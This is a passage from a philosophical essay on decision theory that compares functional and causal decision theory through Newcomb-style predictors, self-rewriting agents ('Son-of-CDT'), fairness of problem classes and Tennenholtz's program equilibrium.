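If the function returns "one box", it also returned "one box" in all 100 earlier games, and the agent wins $1,000,000 in game 101. If it returns "two boxes", it also returned "two boxes" in all the earlier games, and the agent wins $1,000. An FDT agent therefore one-boxes, as it would against a perfect simulator.

The same-function definition covers the link between the agent's earlier and present choices. The rest of the chain is like a scribe copying down what a calculator displays, and Yudkowsky and Soares count the scribe's note as subjunctively dependent on the calculator. So Heighn seems right that the older definition already covers Casper's example. But Casper's reading is understandable, because the sentence that defines subjunctive dependence mentions only systems that compute the same function, not what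 those systems cause.

Heighn's later account could encourage the same misreading. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a post from August 2025, suggests that predicting a calculator's answer to 34 + 42 seems to require knowing which function the calculator implements. But someone who has seen it display 76 for that sum a hundred times can predict the next answer without knowing what addition is.

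### Beating a majority rule

An agent who knows this predictor's rule can earn more by one-boxing just over half the time than by one-boxing every time, a strategy Heighn learned from Soares. Suppose the predictor updates the agent's record after every game. The agent one-boxes in games 1 and 2, then two-boxes in every odd-numbered game and one-boxes in every even-numbered one. She has one-boxed in 2 of 3 games after the third, 3 of 4 after the fourth and 3 of 5 after the fifth, and the proportion never drops to a half. From game 2 onwards she always finds box B full. She alternately wins $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, so her average approaches $1,000,500.

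The predictor now expects one-boxing every time, so her prediction for a game doesn't vary with the agent's choice in that game. She is right only when the agent one-boxes, which happens in about half the games.

The trick depends on the majority rule. A predictor could instead fill box B with probability equal to the share of earlier games in which the agent one-boxed, or fill it only if the agent one-boxed in the previous game. The table shows what the agent would win per game in a long series.

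| Predictor's rule | Always one-box | Always two-box | One-box about half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of earlier games | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,500 |
| Share of earlier games | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $500,500 |
| Previous game only | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $500,500 |

The first figure in the last column assumes that the agent keeps her record just above a half, and the last figure assumes that she alternates. Against the third predictor, an alternating agent finds box B empty whenever she one-boxes and full whenever she two-boxes, so she alternately wins nothing and $1,001,000.

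A CDT agent who knows the rule and cares about her future winnings will also exploit the majority predictor. Her choices cause later predictions, so she will give up $1,000 whenever she needs another one-boxing choice on her record. Some philosophers think this kind of repetition explains the appeal of one-boxing. Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, points out that Nozick's predictor has often predicted this same agent correctly before, so the original puzzle resembles the last game in a series. Christoph Schmidt-Petri (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners’ Dilemmas*, finds Nozick's description ambiguous between a single game and a repeated one. He recommends one-boxing if the game repeats an indefinite number of times and two-boxing if the agent plays only once.

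The majority predictor shows that always one-boxing is not quite the best policy in every long series. Woodward allows for this, saying that taking the extra $1,000 pays if the agent can foresee when the predictor will be wrong. She can easily foresee this when the predictor uses a majority rule.

A known last game also causes less trouble here than in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. There, each player expects the other to defect in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning works back to the start. This predictor follows a fixed rule whatever the agent expects, so she should two-box in the last game but still keep her record above a half until then.

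### Changing the code during the series

Casper replied to Heighn in the comments, conceding that he had failed to cite Yudkowsky and Soares's definition and had probably criticised something closer to MacAskill's version. (The post now quotes the definition.) In his defence, he said their paper never gives an example that shows the minimum conditions for subjunctive dependence.

He still thought his definition was more useful for an agent who can change strategy. Suppose the agent has one-boxed 100 times, so the predictor expects him to one-box again. If the agent wants to outwit her, he shouldn't regard her prediction as depending on what he does next. He thought his definition gave this answer. He found the older definition less clear, because it would be odd to say that the agent and predictor are dependent "so far", and silly to wait until the series is over before deciding.

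Whether his definition gives this answer depends on when the code changes. The table shows the agent's winnings in game 101 under the majority rule.

| When a designer installs the code | One-boxing code | Two-boxing code | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before game 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | 1 |
| Before game 101, after 100 one-boxing choices | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | 0 |
| Before game 101, after 100 two-boxing choices | $0 | $1,000 | 0 |

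Casper's post describes an agent who enters an environment with fixed code, which is the first row, where the prediction depends on the agent. His reply describes the second row, where it doesn't. The same definition gave him opposite answers because it doesn't specify when the change happens. So the case doesn't show that his definition is clearer than the older one.

The designer could also replace the program partway through the series. Suppose the old program one-boxes and the new one two-boxes. If she makes the change after game 50, the final record is 50 one-boxing choices out of 100, which is not a majority, so box B is empty. If she waits until after game 51, the box is full. For game 101, δ is therefore 1 for a change up to the end of game 50, and 0 for any later change.

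With the predictor that goes by the share of one-boxing, δ falls by 0.01 per game, reaching 0.5 after game 50 and 0.01 after game 99. Even then, one-boxing code is worth having. It gives up $1,000 in each of games 100 and 101, but it raises the chance of a full box in game 101 by one percentage point, which is worth $10,000. A program that one-boxes in game 100 and two-boxes in game 101 does $1,000 better.

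Heighn answered Casper that if the agent's source code changes, neither definition implies full dependence. This seems right. If the new program computes a different function, the recorded choices are not outputs of that function, so a prediction based on them doesn't depend on it. We can say this before the series ends, because the definition applies to particular choices. It can link the first 100 games to one another without linking them to game 101.

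### Whether the agent remembers the earlier games

The harder case is an agent whose code stays the same but who can take the history into account. Heighn told Casper that such a program could treat the record as an observation and choose differently each time, so that there would again be no full dependence. This qualifies Heighn's original argument, which assumes that one output settles all 101 choices.

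Yudkowsky and Soares's formula supports the qualification, because an FDT agent's function takes her whole history of observations as input. She thinks her function can't return one output today and another tomorrow *for the same input*. But an agent who remembers 100 games gets a new input in game 101. When she imagines a different output for that input, her earlier choices stay the same. If most of them were one-boxing, she takes both boxes and wins $1,001,000.

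A reader commenting on a post by Abram Demski draws a similar distinction between repeated play with memory, which allows strategies that respond to earlier games, and repeated play without it. An agent who can't tell game 101 from game 1 gets the same input every time, so Heighn's diagram applies exactly, and an FDT agent who has to give a definite answer will one-box. The diagram also applies to an agent who remembers the earlier games but runs a program that ignores them, just as a calculator gives the same answer to a sum however often it has done it before.

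An agent without memory can still exploit the majority rule if she can randomise. Suppose her program one-boxes with a probability of 70%, independently in each game. The chance that she one-boxes in at most half of the first 100 games is about 1 in 45,000, which costs her $22 on average in game 101. But she also has a 30% chance of taking the extra $1,000 in that game, so on average she gains about $278 more than someone who always one-boxes. If she lowered the probability to 60%, the chance of falling short of a majority would rise to about 2.7% and cost her roughly $27,000 on average.

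For an agent who remembers everything and knows the rule from the start, FDT and CDT recommend the same behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a policy, which assigns an act to every possible observation, but using that version makes no difference here. The best policy is to keep the record above a half and to two-box in the last game.

The theories can lead to different winnings if the agent learns the rule only just before game 101 and had believed until then that the predictor was simulating her. A CDT agent will have two-boxed in all 100 earlier games, so she will now find box B empty. An FDT agent will have one-boxed in all of them because she thought she was being simulated, and as a result she can now two-box and win $1,001,000.

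### Records of other behaviour and of other agents

Casper's claim covers more than earlier Newcomb games, because he allows the predictor to use any observations of the agent. Suppose the predictor has seen only whether the agent repays loans, and she fills box B for agents who do. Suppose 90% of one-boxing programs repay their loans and 30% of two-boxing programs do. If a designer picks a program of each kind at random, δ is 0.6, and one-boxing code is worth $599,000 more on average. But a designer who can set the two behaviours separately will write a program that repays loans and two-boxes. The predictor fills box B for that program and for one that repays loans and one-boxes, so δ is zero for that pair.

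The same-function definition is just as ambiguous here. The agent's decision function produced both the repayments and the choice of boxes, but from different inputs. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asked whether we can suppose that one output is different while holding the others fixed. If we can, the prediction doesn't depend on the choice of boxes. If repaying and one-boxing both follow from a more general rule in the agent's program, such as doing whatever she would have promised to do, we might have to change them together. We can't decide this from either definition, so loans don't distinguish the two definitions any better than the earlier games do.

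Heighn argues that any case satisfying Casper's definition must also satisfy the older one, and that a decision procedure can affect the world only where something computes at least part of it. The most promising counterexample may be a predictor who reads a program and proves what it will return without running it. Her δ is 1 for every pairing of a one-boxing program with a two-boxing one, but proving something about a function is not obviously a way of computing it. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably say that she has an accurate representation of the agent's function. The dispute is then about what counts as "computing the same function", and the agent should one-box either way.

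A case that satisfies only the older definition is easier to find. Suppose the predictor has never seen the agent but has watched another robot play 100 games. The robot runs an identical program, which a different team wrote independently, and neither program uses the history of play. By Heighn's reasoning, the prediction depends on the agent's decision function, because that function also produced the robot's choices. But giving the agent different code, at any date, would not change the robot's record, so δ is zero. If the robot one-boxed in every game, Casper's test favours installing a two-boxing program and collecting $1,001,000, while an FDT agent who keeps her program will one-box and collect $1,000,000.

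## An agent that rewrites its own code

In most of the cases so far, a designer chose the agent's program. An agent that can edit its own program makes this choice itself, so we can use it to check Casper's claim that FDT is just CDT used to choose source code. A CDT agent with this ability turns itself only partly into an FDT agent, but Casper's claim implies that it should become one fully.

### One rewrite between two predictors

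Suppose an agent follows CDT and knows this week's schedule:

- **Monday:** Predictor A reads the agent's code.
- **Tuesday:** The agent may rewrite its code.
- **Wednesday:** Predictor B reads the agent's code.
- **Thursday:** The agent plays one Newcomb game with each predictor.

Both predictors are right 99% of the time, and A can foresee any rewriting the agent will do on Tuesday. By then, the agent can't affect what A has already predicted, so it assigns the same probability *q* to A's box B being full, whichever program it considers. Predictor B, however, will read whatever program the agent installs.

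| New program | Expected winnings from A | Expected winnings from B |
|---|---|---|
| One-box for both | $1,000,000 × *q* | $990,000 |
| One-box for A only | $1,000,000 × *q* | $11,000 |
| One-box for B only | $1,000,000 × *q* + $1,000 | $990,000 |
| Two-box for both | $1,000,000 × *q* + $1,000 | $11,000 |

The third program is best for every value of *q*, so the agent rewrites itself to one-box for B and two-box for A. It would pay up to $979,000 to do this, entirely because of B.

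But A foresaw the rewrite and has probably left her box empty. The next table compares the rewritten agent with a CDT agent that can't edit its code and an agent that has followed FDT since before Monday.

| Agent | Choice for A | Choice for B | Total expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, unable to rewrite | Two boxes | Two boxes | $22,000 |
| CDT, rewritten on Tuesday | Two boxes | One box | $1,001,000 |
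| FDT from the start | One box | One box | $1,980,000 |

The rewrite closes exactly half of the gap between CDT and FDT. If the CDT agent had been able to rewrite itself on Sunday, before either predictor read it, it would have chosen to one-box for both and closed the whole gap. On Tuesday, the agent is applying Casper's test to a change of code made that day, so δ is 0 for A and 0.98 for B. Casper's claim is therefore true only of an agent that chooses its code before any predictor has studied it.

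The exception for A is worth only $1,000 to the agent on Tuesday. If programming it cost $2,000, the agent would instead install a program that one-boxes for everybody. A would foresee that too, and the agent could expect $1,980,000, which is $979,000 more than it can expect when the exception is cheap to write.

### Son-of-CDT

Supporters of FDT call the rewritten program "Son-of-CDT". Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an encyclopaedia article that Yudkowsky edited with others, uses the name for whatever algorithm a CDT agent would turn itself into. In the article's example, the agent gains the power to rewrite itself at 7am and plays Newcomb's game at 9am. It wants its future self to one-box if the predictor scans its brain at 8am, but to two-box if the scan was at 6am. The agent treats the two cases differently because its rewriting can cause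 only the later prediction, even though the predictor expects to meet the same program at 9am in both.

Son-of-CDT treats copies the same way, cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma with a copy made after 7am and defecting against one made before. The earlier copy also gains the power to rewrite itself at 7am and makes the same changes, so the two still match and both defect. With the payoffs from the earlier twins example, each would get $1,000 instead of $1,000,000.

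Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the moment of rewriting as having "magical significance" for the new agent. Any agents it builds inherit the date of that rewrite. A descendant built ten years later, facing a new predictor, would still have to ask whether the predictor's information about it could be traced to something the first agent caused by rewriting itself. It's hard to see why a rational agent should care about this.

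Yudkowsky and Soares cite Arntzenius (2008) and Soares and Fallenstein (2015) as showing that, under CDT, an agent should stop using CDT in future problems but keep using it in any Newcomb-like problem already under way. They also cite Burgess (2004), who observes that a CDT agent would eagerly bind itself to one-boxing before the prediction if it could. Burgess accepts that a rational agent's preferences can therefore be inconsistent over time, and Yudkowsky and Soares report that the philosopher James Joyce does too.

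This inconsistency can cost money. In an example from Arbital, a CDT agent pays $100 for an assistant who will threaten to shoot the agent if it takes both boxes. After the prediction has been made, the agent unexpectedly gets a chance to send the assistant away for another $100. It pays, because this lets it take an extra $1,000. If the predictor foresaw all of this, box B is empty and the agent is left with $800.

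The exception for earlier predictions can also expose an agent to threats. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a blackmailer with a computer program that, once started, will publish damaging information unless the agent pays her $1,000. Publication would cost the agent $1,000,000 and also hurt the blackmailer, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay, and her predictions are perfect. If she studies the agent on Wednesday, Son-of-CDT is safe, because it refuses to pay and she leaves it alone. If she studied it on Monday, however, the agent on Tuesday treats the chance of receiving a threat as settled. Paying $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000, so it keeps its policy of paying. The blackmailer foresaw this, so she starts the program and the agent pays. An FDT agent would refuse in both cases and so would receive no threat.

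Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that CDT deserves credit for recognising its own flaws but isn't a strong candidate for the correct theory of rational choice. A causal decision theorist can reply that CDT hasn't recognised any flaw, and that the agent rewrites itself because the new code will influence B, much as someone might take up a habit because it will impress an employer. This explains the rewrite for B well enough, but the agent still loses the money to A.

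### What an FDT agent chooses

Yudkowsky's comment with the example of the raised hand is about logical decision theory, the family of theories that includes FDT. On at least some readings, he rejects Casper's restatement of FDT on the grounds that an agent determines only what its fixed algorithm returns.

In the game with A, a CDT agent choosing its code on Tuesday thinks it is too late to influence her. An FDT agent facing her boxes on Thursday asks what its function should return, and it one-boxes because A modelled that function. It doesn't need to have prepared for this or had access to its own code. Yudkowsky points out that in the raised-hand example, a CDT agent would keep its hand down for the $1,000 and miss the $1,000,000, unless it had a chance to become Son-of-CDT more than a minute earlier.

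He also distinguishes the most rational algorithm from the most useful one to have. A defender of CDT thinks CDT is the most rational algorithm, even though Son-of-CDT would usually serve an agent's goals better. A defender of FDT thinks the same algorithm is both rational and useful in a much wider range of problems. Casper's first principle seems to blur this distinction, because it is about which code would be useful to run but is presented as a theory of what is rational.

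Yudkowsky is surely the better authority on what his theory means, and $979,000 depends on his correction. But under Casper's version, a CDT agent that chooses code on Tuesday only has to consider programs it could really install. The correction loses this advantage. To one-box for A by Yudkowsky's reasoning, the agent must compare two outputs of a function that can return only one of them, and nobody has explained how to do that. The agent could instead imagine that its code was changed before Monday, which involves nothing impossible but is no longer something it can choose.

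### Rewards for the program itself

The program a CDT agent installs also depends on whom it expects to meet. If it expects to meet the predictor who rewards only agents that choose alphabetically, it should install a program that chooses alphabetically. Yudkowsky accepts that even an FDT agent would want that program, though the agent would regard it as useful but irrational.

Casper's post describes a similar case he calls the mind police. A powerful agent reads the minds of those it meets and destroys anyone who uses a particular decision theory, say FDT. Casper asks whether an FDT agent should overwrite its code before the mind police arrive. Doing so would clearly leave the agent better off, but he isn't sure a functional decision theorist would do it.

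FDT's formula seems to give a definite answer. Overwriting the code is an act like any other, and if the agent's function returns "overwrite", the agent survives. In the schedule above, an FDT agent that expects the police on Wednesday should rewrite itself on Tuesday. If the police instead read its code on Monday and act on what they find, nothing it does on Tuesday will help, because it was running FDT when they looked.

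Casper suggests dividing decision theories into static ones, which never overwrite themselves, and "autoupdatable" ones, which might. As he notes, this only postpones the difficulty, since the police could destroy every agent with an autoupdatable theory. For any theory, we can imagine police who target its followers.

CDT can't be faulted just for sometimes recommending its own replacement, because any sensible theory would do the same with the police on their way. Yudkowsky and Soares have a narrower complaint. CDT still recommends that the agent replace it before Predictor B arrives, even though she looks only at whether the agent will one-box, not at which theory it follows.

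The source-code test does not detect this difference between B and the police. If a designer installs FDT, the police destroy the agent, and if the designer installs something else, they let it live. The agent's code fully determines whether it survives, so δ, measured here as the change in its chance of survival, is 1. By this test, the police's behaviour depends on the agent even more than B's does.

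Casper's wording partly avoids this problem because it covers only predictions of an agent's *actions*, and the police don't predict any. But the alphabetical predictor, whom Arbital calls Upsilon, does predict an action, and she too can have a δ of 1.

We can test both Upsilon and the police by comparing programs that make the same choices. Suppose one robot runs FDT and another always acts the same way by following an enormous table of what FDT would choose in every situation. An ordinary Newcomb predictor fills box B for both, but police who hunt for FDT destroy only the first. The police must therefore be responding to something other than the robots' choices.

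The same-function definition handles this case well. Both robots compute the same decision function, so its output can't explain why the police treat them differently. When an FDT agent imagines its function returning "two boxes", it imagines B predicting two-boxing, but it has no reason to imagine the police finding a different program. We could add a rule to Casper's test that programs that make the same choices must receive the same prediction. That would exclude Upsilon and the police, but it would group programs by the function they compute, which is the central idea of the definition Casper wanted to replace.

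### Are these problems unfair?

Defenders of FDT set such cases aside as unfair. In *Fair problem class*, Yudkowsky calls a class of problems fair if agents' payoffs depend only on their choices and policies, not directly on their algorithms. Yudkowsky and Soares defend the distinction by arguing that agents have some control over what they choose, even if they have none over which decision procedure they run.

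According to Arbital, causal decision theorists use a stricter standard, considering a problem fair if the result depends only on the agent's physical act and not on anyone's prediction of it. CDT agents do as well as anyone in such problems. For FDT, Arbital's article allows the result to depend on how the agent is disposed to behave in any situation. Each theory thus tends to do well on the problems it considers fair, so fairness is a poor way to choose between them without an independent reason to prefer one standard.

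Even supporters of FDT disagree about which problems are fair. Yudkowsky and Soares count a problem as fair only if the outcome depends on the agent's behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". Their example of an unfair problem is a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to anyone she predicts would two-box in Newcomb's problem, which penalises an agent for what it would do in a different problem. This problem is fair by Arbital's broader standard, because the outcome depends only on how the agent is disposed to behave.

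An agent that expected to meet both this mind reader and Newcomb's predictor would have to consider both encounters together. If the mind reader is infallible and the predictor is right 99% of the time, a policy of one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,011,000. An FDT agent that chooses one policy for both encounters should therefore two-box, so the mind reader doesn't seem to be a special difficulty for FDT.

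A footnote in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper describes a more troublesome game, in which someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses, while agents with other theories may win. The punishment depends only on what players do, yet it seems unfair to FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather compare the FDT agent's result with that of a CDT agent playing against a copy of a CDT agent. They admit they have no general, principled way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem for another.

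MacAskill takes up this weakness in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He thinks the claim that FDT does best in fair problems is a weak argument if its supporters can't define that class of problems or explain why it matters. He adds that even a good definition wouldn't settle the main question. Causal decision theorists think two-boxing has the higher expected utility in Newcomb's problem, so saying that FDT "does better" there assumes they are wrong.

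MacAskill makes a related objection. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether it would be good news to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and he answers that it depends on the world she lives in. If people there burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope that she followed something else. In any world, he wouldn't want her to work through any of these theories before every decision, because simple rules of thumb would serve her better.

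MacAskill is right that the lack of a definition of fair problems weakens the claim that FDT wins more. But it is still useful to separate dependence on an agent's choice from dependence on its code, even if nobody ever draws up a complete list of fair problems. An agent facing two boxes is deciding what to choose, and a predictor who responds only to choices gives it a reason to choose one way or the other. The mind police respond to the agent's code, so they give it no such reason unless it can rewrite that code.

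In his comments on the essay, Demski proposed a more definite standard, which judges policies by their expected utility under the agent's initial beliefs. MacAskill replied that someone who expected to prefer an avocado sandwich to a hummus one, but has since tasted both and preferred hummus, should obviously take the hummus. Demski answered that the best policy was always to taste both and pick the one you like, so his standard recommends hummus too.

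This is a good answer about sandwiches, but it doesn't explain why someone should keep following the policy that used to look best after learning that departing from it would turn out better.

### Judging dispositions and commitments

MacAskill's own proposal, which he calls global CDT, allows an act and a disposition to receive different verdicts. Whether we are evaluating acts, characters, sets of rules or anything else, the right one is the one that maximises expected utility, counting only what it causes. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting may be the right act even though the right kind of person to be is someone who cooperates, because other people notice what kind of person they are dealing with. MacAskill holds that the act of cooperating is irrational but comes from a disposition that it is rational to have, so he denies that cooperation is both rational and irrational.

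Joyce describes a causal decision theorist, Rachel, who takes much the same view. Rachel takes the extra $1,000 in a Newcomb problem, while Irene refuses it and gets rich. Rachel admits that she wishes she were Irene's type, but she means that she wishes she had had Irene's *options*, and she still thinks that taking the $1,000 is right for either type. Arbital replies that Rachel's algorithm is deciding at that moment what type she is, and that she is bound to two-box only because she believes she has no control over it. Rachel would presumably answer that discovering her type is not the same as controlling it.

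Global CDT explains why the CDT agent should rewrite itself for B. For A, its answer depends on when the agent starts to have the disposition. The best disposition to *acquire* on Tuesday is to two-box for A, but the best one to *have had* since Sunday is to one-box for her, and "the right sort of person to be" could mean either. MacAskill's proposal also gives an agent separate verdicts on acts and dispositions without saying which to follow when they conflict. If the agent is disposed to one-box but could still resist on Thursday, the verdict on acts is that it should resist.

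The July 2026 post on "commitment theory", mentioned earlier for its version of the Bomb puzzle, tries to supply the missing instruction. It keeps CDT's verdicts about which acts are rational and adds a separate principle, which is to do whatever it would have been good to have committed yourself to doing. The post invites readers to adopt this principle immediately, as a single "great commitment" covering every future situation. Someone who makes this commitment refuses to pay blackmailers and keeps promises to rescuers. According to the post, the principle gives the same practical advice as FDT, without the claims that an agent can change the past or that the resulting acts are rational in themselves.

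The post argues that global CDT can't match this in situations an agent never anticipated. One example is a game called counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she pays the agent $10,000 only if she predicts that it would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth $4,950 on average. But suppose the agent hears about the game only after the coin has landed tails, and that earlier events had already determined how it would land. No disposition the agent could adopt now would cause it to gain anything, so global CDT gives it no reason to pay, whereas an agent that had already made the great commitment would still pay.

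The author is too quick to call the great commitment tautologically good. On Tuesday, a CDT agent can commit to one-boxing for every predictor or only for those who haven't yet studied it. The agent calculates that the second commitment, which is Son-of-CDT, is worth $1,000 more. Following "whatever it would have been good to have committed to" leads to FDT's advice about A only if the agent imagines committing before Monday. A causal decision theorist will ask why it should imagine that when it is committing on Tuesday.

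According to a footnote in the post, people needn't worry about Son-of-CDT in practice, because nobody was predicting them closely enough before their commitment for it to matter. If A can't tell which agents will make an exception for her, the exception costs nothing and earns $1,000. But because the box holds $1,000,000 when filled, the exception loses money on average if she is more than a tenth of a percentage point less likely to fill it for agents who will make the exception. Even a very poor judge of the agent's future behaviour could meet that condition.

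## Two programs with different code

Casper's test is to change one program and see what else changes. But programs with different code can make exactly the same choices. A bubble sort swaps neighbouring items until a list is in order, while a quicksort keeps splitting the list around one of its items. They share almost no code, yet both return the same sorted list. Similarly, suppose one team writes an agent that works out each choice step by step, and another team, which has never heard of the first, writes one that looks up the same choices in a table. The agents play the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from the earlier twins example, and neither can see the other's code.

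The two programs will choose alike, but replacing one doesn't change the other, so δ is zero, as it was for the distant civilisations that wrote identical programs, and the test favours defection. If the link between two agents were identical code, renaming a variable in one program would break the link without changing any choice. Source code therefore seems too fine a unit for describing what such agents share. The same-function definition uses a coarser unit and covers both pairs of agents, but it works only if there is a fact about which function a physical system computes.

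### Calculators with reversed signs

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that there is no fact about whether two physical processes compute the same function. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign only when the ordinary one doesn't. For 6288 + 1048 it displays −7336, and for 3 − 5 it displays 2. If the minus sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator reverses the sign of the answer, so it computes a different function. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, it computes the same function in another notation. MacAskill thinks the physical processes alone don't determine which description is correct, because what the calculators compute depends on how people read the displays.

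He applies this even to a predictor who simulates the agent. Suppose the predictor's computer prints 0 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing. Someone who read the symbols the other way round would say the computer and the agent compute different functions, and FDT might then recommend two-boxing. This example is not very troubling, because the predictor fills box B when the computer prints 0. The agent cares about the money, and the predictor's use of the symbols determines which one leads to it.

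MacAskill's other worry, which is harder to dismiss, is that one physical process may compute many functions at once. On most accounts of physical computation, a process computes a function if its states map onto the steps of the computation, and there are usually many such mappings. Some part of the US economy might, by accident, compute the agent's decision function. When she imagined her function returning "two boxes", she would then have to imagine a different economy too, and the difference could easily matter more to her than $1,000,000.

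Accidental matches are easy to find if one looks at only a few choices. Suppose an agent has made ten choices between two options, and someone compares them with ten daily rises and falls of an unrelated economic indicator. The chance of a perfect match is 1 in 512, if "rise" may stand for either option. Someone who searched 100,000 such indicators could expect to find about 195 that matched.

### Relabelling inputs and outputs

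Pragmatic FDT, the July 2026 variant of the theory, doesn't try to say when two algorithms are really the same. It asks instead whether someone can translate between them. Let *f* be the agent's input-output map and *g* the map of some other system. An isomorphism is an invertible relabelling, φ, which turns the inputs and outputs of *f* into those of *g* so that

*g* = φ ∘ *f* ∘ φ⁻¹

Read from right to left, the right-hand side translates an input to *g* into an input to *f*, applies *f*, and translates the answer back. The result must equal what *g* returns. For the two calculators, φ leaves the inputs unchanged and reverses the sign of the answers. The ordinary calculator turns 6288 + 1048 into 7336, φ turns 7336 into −7336, and the foreign calculator displays −7336 for the same input. This works whatever the foreign engineers meant by the minus sign.

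The relabelling need not cover everything. One calculator may have a key that the other lacks, and two negotiators from the same culture may match only in how they respond to a low offer. But an isomorphism on its own says very little. An agent that always one-boxes is isomorphic to one that always two-boxes, because φ can simply swap the names of the options. To get any use out of an isomorphism, an agent has to know which relabelling is correct and what the other system's outputs do to her winnings. Pragmatic FDT makes this a condition. Its followers decide in four steps:

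1. Work out what CDT recommends and what that is worth.
2. Search for likely isomorphisms between one's own decision process and other processes in the world.
3. For each one, find the input-output map that would pay best if the other process followed suit. Weight this by the probability that the isomorphism holds, and assume that otherwise the world takes no notice.
4. Adopt the best map found if it beats CDT's recommendation, and follow CDT if none does.

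The search uses ordinary methods, such as comparing two programs' code or running both on a wide range of inputs to look for a disagreement. These methods work quite well on the economy. If the agent fixes the relabelling and watches the 195 matching indicators through ten more choices, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten, so probably none will. She has no reason to think that any given one will match her next choice, so she has no reason to take them into account.

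This makes dependence partly a matter of what the agent can discover. Pragmatic FDT accepts that two agents in the same situation can receive different advice because one is better at finding isomorphisms. That seems tolerable in a theory meant to guide limited agents, but it leaves MacAskill's question about the facts unanswered.

A more serious difficulty is that the tests show only that *g* matches *f* as *f* actually is, while Step 3 assumes that *g* would still match if the agent adopted a different map. Under Pragmatic FDT, this assumption fails for a gene that predicts two-boxing, because nobody has seen the gene change with the agent's decision. But nobody will see the look-up table change with the other team's agent either, because reprogramming one leaves the other as it was. If a predictor copies the agent's program, an experiment can show that changing the program changes the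 prediction. But the assumption that two programs would change together merely because they have the same input-output map comes from FDT, not from any test.

### Functions that are only similar

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a critique from June 2026, repeats the argument about calculators and then considers agents who are merely alike. It raises the question of whether, if an agent's function had returned something else, her brother's or an almost exact copy's would have done so too. Even Newcomb's predictor probably runs a slightly different algorithm from the agent's, so the critique concludes that FDT doesn't give a clear answer in Newcomb's problem either.

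An obvious repair is to ask how likely the other function is to return "one box" given that the agent's does. The critic objects that this turns FDT into a form of EDT, which would one-box against a predictor who looks at a gene. Restricting the repair to correlations with other algorithms would exclude the gene, but it would still fail in a version of the smoking lesion problem that includes an algorithm. Suppose the algorithm checks whether the agent has the lesion and, if she does, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. Her choice is then correlated with the algorithm's output, so under the restricted repair she shouldn't smoke. The critic concludes that FDT needs a measure of similarity based neither on correlated choices nor on irrelevant resemblances, such as making similar jokes, and doubts that one exists.

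δ is such a measure where one system's code affects the other. It is zero for the lesion-checking algorithm, because giving the agent a program that smokes doesn't change what that algorithm finds. But δ is no help with the two teams' agents, where the only link is that their functions agree.

The critic also raises a paradox for FDT. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a twin who is psychologically identical to her at all times before they play, and the twin defects. The agent should defect against a defector. But if she defects, the two have chosen alike and seem to run the same algorithm, so FDT tells her to cooperate. If she cooperates, they have chosen differently and run different algorithms, so she should defect. The critic stipulates that she doesn't base her choice on the twin's, and asks what she has most reason to do given all the facts, whether or not she knows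 them.

The loop arises only if the choices in this one game determine whether the algorithms are the same. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid it by stipulating that their twins reason in the same way from the same considerations. That is reasonable, but it compares how the twins reach their choices as well as which choices they make, so it moves the same-function definition back towards source code. Pragmatic FDT avoids the loop by having the agent estimate the probability of a match before she chooses. With a million dollars at stake, she cooperates if that probability is above one in a thousand. This gives her a way to decide, but it doesn't determine which answer is correct given all the facts.

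The theory has a gap when an agent faces an unfamiliar opponent. Suppose she knows only that an alien program works on entirely different principles from her own and makes the same choice as she does 90% of the time. Under EDT, the expected payoff is $900,000 for cooperating and $101,000 for defecting. The same-function definition gives her no obvious reason to cooperate, because the two functions only tend to agree. She would have a better reason if the alien program could read hers and respond to it.

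### Programs that cooperate only with copies

Game theorists have studied players who can do this. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considers a game in which each player submits a program to choose on her behalf. A program is a set of instructions, but it is also a file that other programs can read. Each player can therefore submit this program:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

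If both players submit it, the files match and both programs cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the files differ and the other program defects against her. With the usual payoffs, she then gets at most $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. Neither player can do better by changing her program alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium in which the strategies are programs. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium.

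The same idea works in other games. Tennenholtz proves that a program equilibrium can produce any outcome the players could reach by their choices, provided each player gets at least as much as she would if the others tried to minimize her payoff. Each program plays its part in that outcome as long as all the files match. If one differs, the others punish the player who submitted it.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, use the name CliqueBot for the program that cooperates only with copies of itself, and trace it back to work from the 1980s. Its weakness is that it compares text, so a single extra character in one copy makes both programs defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that even adding a comment ends cooperation, although a comment has no effect on what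 a program does. Two versions in different programming languages would also defect against each other.

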